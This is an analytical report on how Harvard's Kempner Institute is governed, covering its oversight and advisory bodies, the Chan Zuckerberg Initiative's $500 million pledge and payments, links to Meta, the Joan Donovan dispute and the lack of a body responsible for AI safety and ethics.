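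Professors without a Kempner appointment can apply for an Accelerator Award, which provides computing time rather than cash. The institute launched the programme in June 2025. Lang (2026), in *Kempner Institute Announces 2026 Accelerator Awards Request for Proposals*, reported that winners could use up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days, or about 46,000 GPU-hours. By July 2026, Amin had an award supporting DafnySynth, a system that writes software, proves that it is correct and repairs it. The institute announced the winners of a separate autumn round on 30 November.

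## Oversight, advice and the funder

The Kempner Institute reports to Harvard's provost, who has the clearest authority over it. An Oversight Committee probably shares the provost's power to make or block decisions. A steering committee of Harvard professors helps guide the institute, and a Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) of outside experts gives advice that the co-directors are free to reject. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) provides the founding gift. CZI's formal rights depend on a grant agreement that neither it nor Harvard seems to have published.

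### The Oversight Committee

When the Kempner Institute (2023) announced its advisory board in October 2023, it identified Alan Garber as Harvard's provost and chair of the Oversight Committee. Harvard does not seem to have published a list of the committee's members, a description of its powers or any record of its meetings.

The committee's current chair is also uncertain. Garber has since become Harvard's president. John F. Manning became interim provost in March 2024 and permanent provost later that year, according to The New York Times' *Harvard Names Conservative Legal Scholar as Permanent Provost*. Manning probably took over as chair, since the institute reports to the provost. But Garber could have kept the position, or Harvard could have dissolved the committee.

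How strong a check the committee is on the co-directors depends on whether it approves the budget and can replace them, or only hears an annual report. Donors sometimes get a seat on the body that oversees their gift, but without a list of members it is impossible to tell whether CZI has a seat on this committee.

### The steering committee

Harvard SEAS named ten founding members of the steering committee in 2021:

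| School | Founding members |
|---|---|
| SEAS | Boaz Barak and Finale Doshi-Velez (computer science) |
| SEAS and FAS | Susan Murphy (computer science and statistics) |
| SEAS and Harvard Business School | Fernanda Viégas (computer science) |
| FAS | Catherine Dulac and Venkatesh Murthy (molecular and cellular biology); Samuel Gershman (psychology) |
| HMS | Robert Gentleman and Isaac "Zak" Kohane (biomedical informatics) |
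| School of Public Health | Francesca Dominici (biostatistics) |

Computing and statistics were well represented on the committee. Even the two members from the Medical School work on computing for biology and medicine. Nobody came from the school's Department of Neurobiology, although Sabatini, who belongs to that department, was already a co-director. Harvard did not announce that the committee would vote on budgets, appointments or research projects, so it probably guides the co-directors rather than overruling them.

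Barak, Gershman, Murphy and Murthy later became associate faculty, so any of them who stayed on the committee would be helping to guide an institute whose computers they use. Universities often run committees this way, and people who use a cluster know what it needs, but the overlap makes the committee less useful as an independent check.

Harvard does not seem to have published a later list of members, and the steering committee may no longer meet. On 30 November 2026, the menu on the Kempner Institute's website listed no board or committee under "About Us" or "People". The institute had few professors of its own in 2021. Its Investigators and associates now have faculty meetings, where they may do some of the work the committee once did.

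### The Scientific Advisory Board

The institute announced the SAB on 30 October 2023. Its six members would meet the co-directors and other leaders to discuss the institute's scientific and engineering objectives.

| Member | Post in October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer of OpenAI |
| Joelle Pineau | Vice-president for AI research at Meta; professor at McGill University |
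| Stephen Quake | Head of science at CZI; professor at Stanford University |
| Aviv Regev | Head of research and early development at Genentech, a biotechnology company |
| Eero Simoncelli | Director of the Flatiron Institute's Center for Computational Neuroscience; professor at New York University |
| Karel Svoboda | Executive director of the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics |

Three of the six members worked for companies, two of which, OpenAI and Meta, were building large AI models. The co-directors wanted to study the kinds of problems these companies work on, so advice from people who ran that research would be useful. The companies might also benefit from seeing the institute's plans early, although Harvard has not said what the members see or whether they must keep it confidential.

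According to the announcement, the board's members would serve an initial two-year term from September 2024, eleven months after the institute named them. The Harvard Gazette's *Kempner Institute names scientific advisory board of visionary leaders in AI* gives the same date, but it reprints the institute's text and is not independent confirmation. The institute may have planned the gap, or it may have meant September 2023. In either case, the terms would have ended by September 2026, and the institute does not seem to have announced a renewal or a new board.

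The Kempner Institute's *Scientific Advisory Board (SAB)* page still listed the same six people in May 2026, with their job titles from 2023. At least one title was out of date. *Heading off disease with continuous protein monitoring* (2025), the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's October newsletter, called Quake the initiative's former head of science. The page is therefore weak evidence that all six were still serving that May.

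### The gift and the payments so far

CZI pledged $500 million over 15 years, or about $33 million a year, to pay for ten faculty posts, computing equipment and support for students and postdocs. Harvard Magazine calculated that the annual amount was more than 10% of the non-federal funding Harvard received for sponsored research in the 2021 fiscal year.

CZI is a limited liability company, which can invest and campaign politically as well as make grants. The Kempner payments come from a related charity, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation, which must make its tax returns public. In its *Return of Private Foundation* for 2023, the foundation reported paying Harvard $30 million for the institute, about a fifth of all the grants it paid that year. In its 2024 return, it reported $29.6 million, about an eighth of that year's total.

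An earlier payment seems to have been much larger. A grants database, GrantExec's *Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation*, lists $100 million to Harvard for the Kempner in 2023. The year must be wrong, because the foundation's own return for 2023 lists $30 million. The payment probably belongs to 2022, since GrantExec lists the foundation's assets as $5.41 billion, which matches the figure for the end of that year. The amount is less certain than those of the later two payments because the database has other mistakes, such as placing Harvard in Austin, Texas.

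If all three figures are right, the foundation paid $159.6 million from 2022 to 2024. That is 32% of the pledge in the first fifth of the period, compared with $100 million if payments had been even. The remaining $340.4 million would average about $28 million a year over the next 12 years.

A new institute has good reason to want more money early, because it must buy equipment at the start, while its salary costs rise gradually as professors arrive. Martinez and Mezitis (2023), in *Harvard’s Kempner Institute Expands Academic Computing Cluster, Adds Nearly 400 GPUs*, reported that the institute bought nearly 400 processors in October 2023, when only one of its six Investigators had arrived. But the tax returns show when the foundation paid Harvard but not when the institute spent the money, and Harvard could have saved part of an early payment for later years.

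The foundation did not include Harvard in its 2024 list of grants approved for future payment, but this probably doesn't mean the pledge had lapsed. The list totals only $27.5 million, while the foundation's balance sheet shows that it owed about $420 million in grants at the end of the year. The difference could cover the rest of the Kempner pledge, although the foundation does not break it down by recipient.

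Without the grant agreement, it is unclear whether CZI can delay or cancel payments, whether payments depend on targets such as filling the ten faculty posts, or what CZI and Harvard plan for the end of the 15 years. The institute is also open to other donors through a "Support the Kempner" page on its website. The site advertises a Moise Y. Safra Collaborative Research Award, whose name suggests that another donor has already contributed.

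### CZI's reorganisation

CZI changed its structure four years into the pledge. On 6 November 2025, Biohub (2025) announced a large programme by Chan and Zuckerberg to combine AI and biology to fight disease. Biohub had begun as CZI's network of biomedical research institutes. It became the name for all of CZI's scientific teams, according to Biohub's *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology*. The couple also moved most of their giving to science, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Zuckerberg, Chan shift bulk of philanthropy to science*.

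Neither Harvard nor CZI seems to have announced any effect on the Kempner. The largest expansion of the Kempner's cluster came four months later, in March 2026, so the institute probably did not expect a sudden cut. It also fits CZI's new priorities better than the housing and education projects that CZI was still funding in 2024. The risk is greater in the long run. Biohub now has its own AI researchers, and the Kempner might have to compete with them for money when the pledge ends.

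The reorganisation also makes it unclear who represents CZI on the advisory board. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2022) appointed Quake head of science that June, and he joined the board "ex officio", meaning that the seat came with his job. Alex Rives, who co-founded the AI company EvolutionaryScale, is now head of science at Biohub. If the seat still goes with the job, Rives would be the obvious person to take it, but the institute has not announced this. Its board page no longer describes Quake as ex officio, so he may have stayed on in a personal capacity.

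### Ties to Meta and other companies

Quake's seat is the only formal role for CZI in the institute's governance that Harvard has made public. Pineau worked for Meta, which is separate from CZI. Meta is a company with shareholders and CZI is a philanthropy, but Zuckerberg has a leading role in both. He is Meta's chief executive, and the CZI Foundation listed him as its only trustee in 2023 and 2024. According to The Harvard Crimson, he and Chan have pledged to give CZI 99% of their Meta shares, so CZI's wealth depends heavily on Meta's success.

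Speakers from Meta at the institute's launch in 2022 included Pineau and Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative also listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, so the event did not favour one company.

Some of the institute's people have worked in industry too. Kakade was both a professor and a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research when Harvard announced his appointment in 2021. Former research fellows have gone to Meta and Apple. Such moves are normal in AI, where companies hire many of the field's researchers and own most of the largest computers. These moves give companies informal influence over what young scientists think is worth studying, but no say in the institute's decisions.

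### Could the funder steer the research?

A donor can influence research without interfering in any particular project. The Harvard Crimson (2022) argued in an editorial that large gifts give billionaires influence over which questions get resources and, to some extent, how researchers study them. Chan and Zuckerberg chose to fund an institute on brains and AI, and Harvard accepted. The university now has a $500 million programme on that subject, but no comparable funding from the couple for other subjects, such as the harms of social media.

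The donors also had views about how the institute should work. In *Zuckerberg and Chan Share Vision for AI Research at Kempner Institute Launch*, Soshi reported that Chan described a three-part plan for research, computation and education, and that Zuckerberg called the institute "a big bet on the students". Harvard's president at the time, Lawrence Bacow, told the audience that the couple had at least as much expertise in the subject as the people they would be supporting. He was partly complimenting generous donors, but a university that sees its donors as experts may find it harder to turn down their scientific suggestions.

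Harvard also has reasons beyond the Kempner to keep the couple happy. CZI gave $12.1 million for public service programmes at Harvard College in 2017 and $30 million for an early education project in 2018. In 2023 the CZI Foundation paid another $2.5 million for Opportunity Insights, a Harvard centre that studies economic mobility. If payments to the Kempner depend on CZI's continued approval, the institute's leaders might avoid projects that would annoy the funder, even if no one asked them to.

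Harvard appoints the institute's professors jointly with its schools, and CZI does not employ them. Those with tenure can criticise a donor without losing their jobs. Quake held one of six seats on a board that could only advise. A 15-year pledge may also give researchers more freedom than short grants, which they must keep applying to renew.

The Crimson's editors shared the worry about "undue influence" but still supported the gift. They argued that Zuckerberg would pay for research on these questions anyway, and that it was better for Harvard professors, with their academic freedom and relative openness, to do it than for people who reported directly to him. This is a good argument for accepting the money, but it does not show that the safeguards work. The editors also assumed that the institute's research would replace some of Meta's, but Zuckerberg can easily fund both.

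The safeguards protect individual professors better than they protect the institute's overall direction. Tenure does not guarantee money or computing time for a neglected subject, and it does not cover postdocs and engineers. The provost could defend the institute against pressure from CZI, but the provost also helps run a university that wants more gifts.

Influence would also be hard to recognise from outside. For example, the institute's 2026 postdoc opening in protein and cell biology fits Biohub's interests. CZI might have encouraged it, but Harvard has many biologists who would want it anyway. Nobody seems to have publicly accused CZI or Meta of changing or blocking a Kempner project.

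### The Donovan dispute

The most serious accusation about the gift came from Joan Donovan, who led a project on disinformation at the Kennedy School, Harvard's school of public policy. In a disclosure published by Whistleblower Aid (2023), a legal non-profit, she accused the school of shutting down her work to protect donors connected to Meta. The disclosure links the alleged shutdown to CZI's pledge, which Donovan's side believed was the largest in Harvard's history.

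In October 2021 Donovan began planning a public archive of the Facebook Files, internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had collected. CZI announced its gift two months later. In *Disinformation scholar accuses Harvard of muzzling her work related to Facebook*, Bajak (2023) reported Donovan's claim that the school's dean, Douglas Elmendorf, then stopped her from hiring, raising money and starting projects. She left in August 2023 and asked Harvard's general counsel, the Massachusetts attorney general and the US Department of Education to investigate.

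The Kennedy School denied that Facebook had influenced its decisions. It told Bajak that Donovan was a staff member, that only faculty could lead research projects, and that it had tried to find a professor to take over hers. Donovan said she knew of no such search. The school also said it had received none of the CZI gift, which went to an unrelated AI initiative.

Harvard eventually released an archive, although Donovan called it less ambitious and less open than her plan. Meta asked for more than 800 redactions, and the Kennedy School team made about 160, nearly all to remove the names of junior employees or people outside the company. This is some evidence that Meta did not control the archive, but it does not show why Donovan's project ended.

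The timing fits Donovan's account but does not prove it. The school's point about the money is relevant because Elmendorf had no Kempner funding to lose, but a dean might still want to protect a major donor to the university. Donovan also suggested a motive unrelated to the gift. According to Columbia Journalism Review, she pointed out that Elmendorf was a friend of Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer, and had advised her when she was a student at Harvard.

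The dispute did not involve the Kempner's research. It matters to the institute mainly because the case for its independence depends on Harvard's administrators resisting donor pressure, and Donovan accused one of them of giving in. It also shows the limits of academic freedom for people without faculty posts, including the Kempner's fellows and engineers.

### Responsibility for safety and ethics

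None of the institute's governing or advisory bodies has a publicly stated duty to review AI safety or ethics. The SAB's stated subjects are science and engineering. When Harvard announced the steering committee, it said the institute would bring together experts in six fields, from computer science to cognitive science, and ethics was not among them. The Oversight Committee might consider such questions, but its duties are not public. The *About the Kempner* page says the institute's work is for humanity's benefit and aims at more accurate and reliable systems, but it does not make anyone responsible for judging the risks.

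The Crimson's editors noticed this gap in 2022. They wrote that the institute seemed largely unconcerned with the ethics of AI, including racist and sexist behaviour by machine learning systems and the possibility that a very capable AI with the wrong values could threaten humanity's existence. They wanted Harvard to create a separate institute for AI ethics rather than give this work to the Kempner, which they thought should follow ethical principles set elsewhere, as other scientific institutes do. They also saw an advantage in the omission, because they doubted that Chan and Zuckerberg were the right people to fund research on AI ethics.

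A separate ethics institute would keep that research away from the donors, but it would have no authority over the Kempner's projects. Someone would still have to decide, for example, whether to publish a powerful model trained on the Kempner's cluster. Kakade promised in 2021 to work within ethical frameworks, but the Kempner has not publicly named a person or committee to make such decisions, so they would probably fall to the co-directors.
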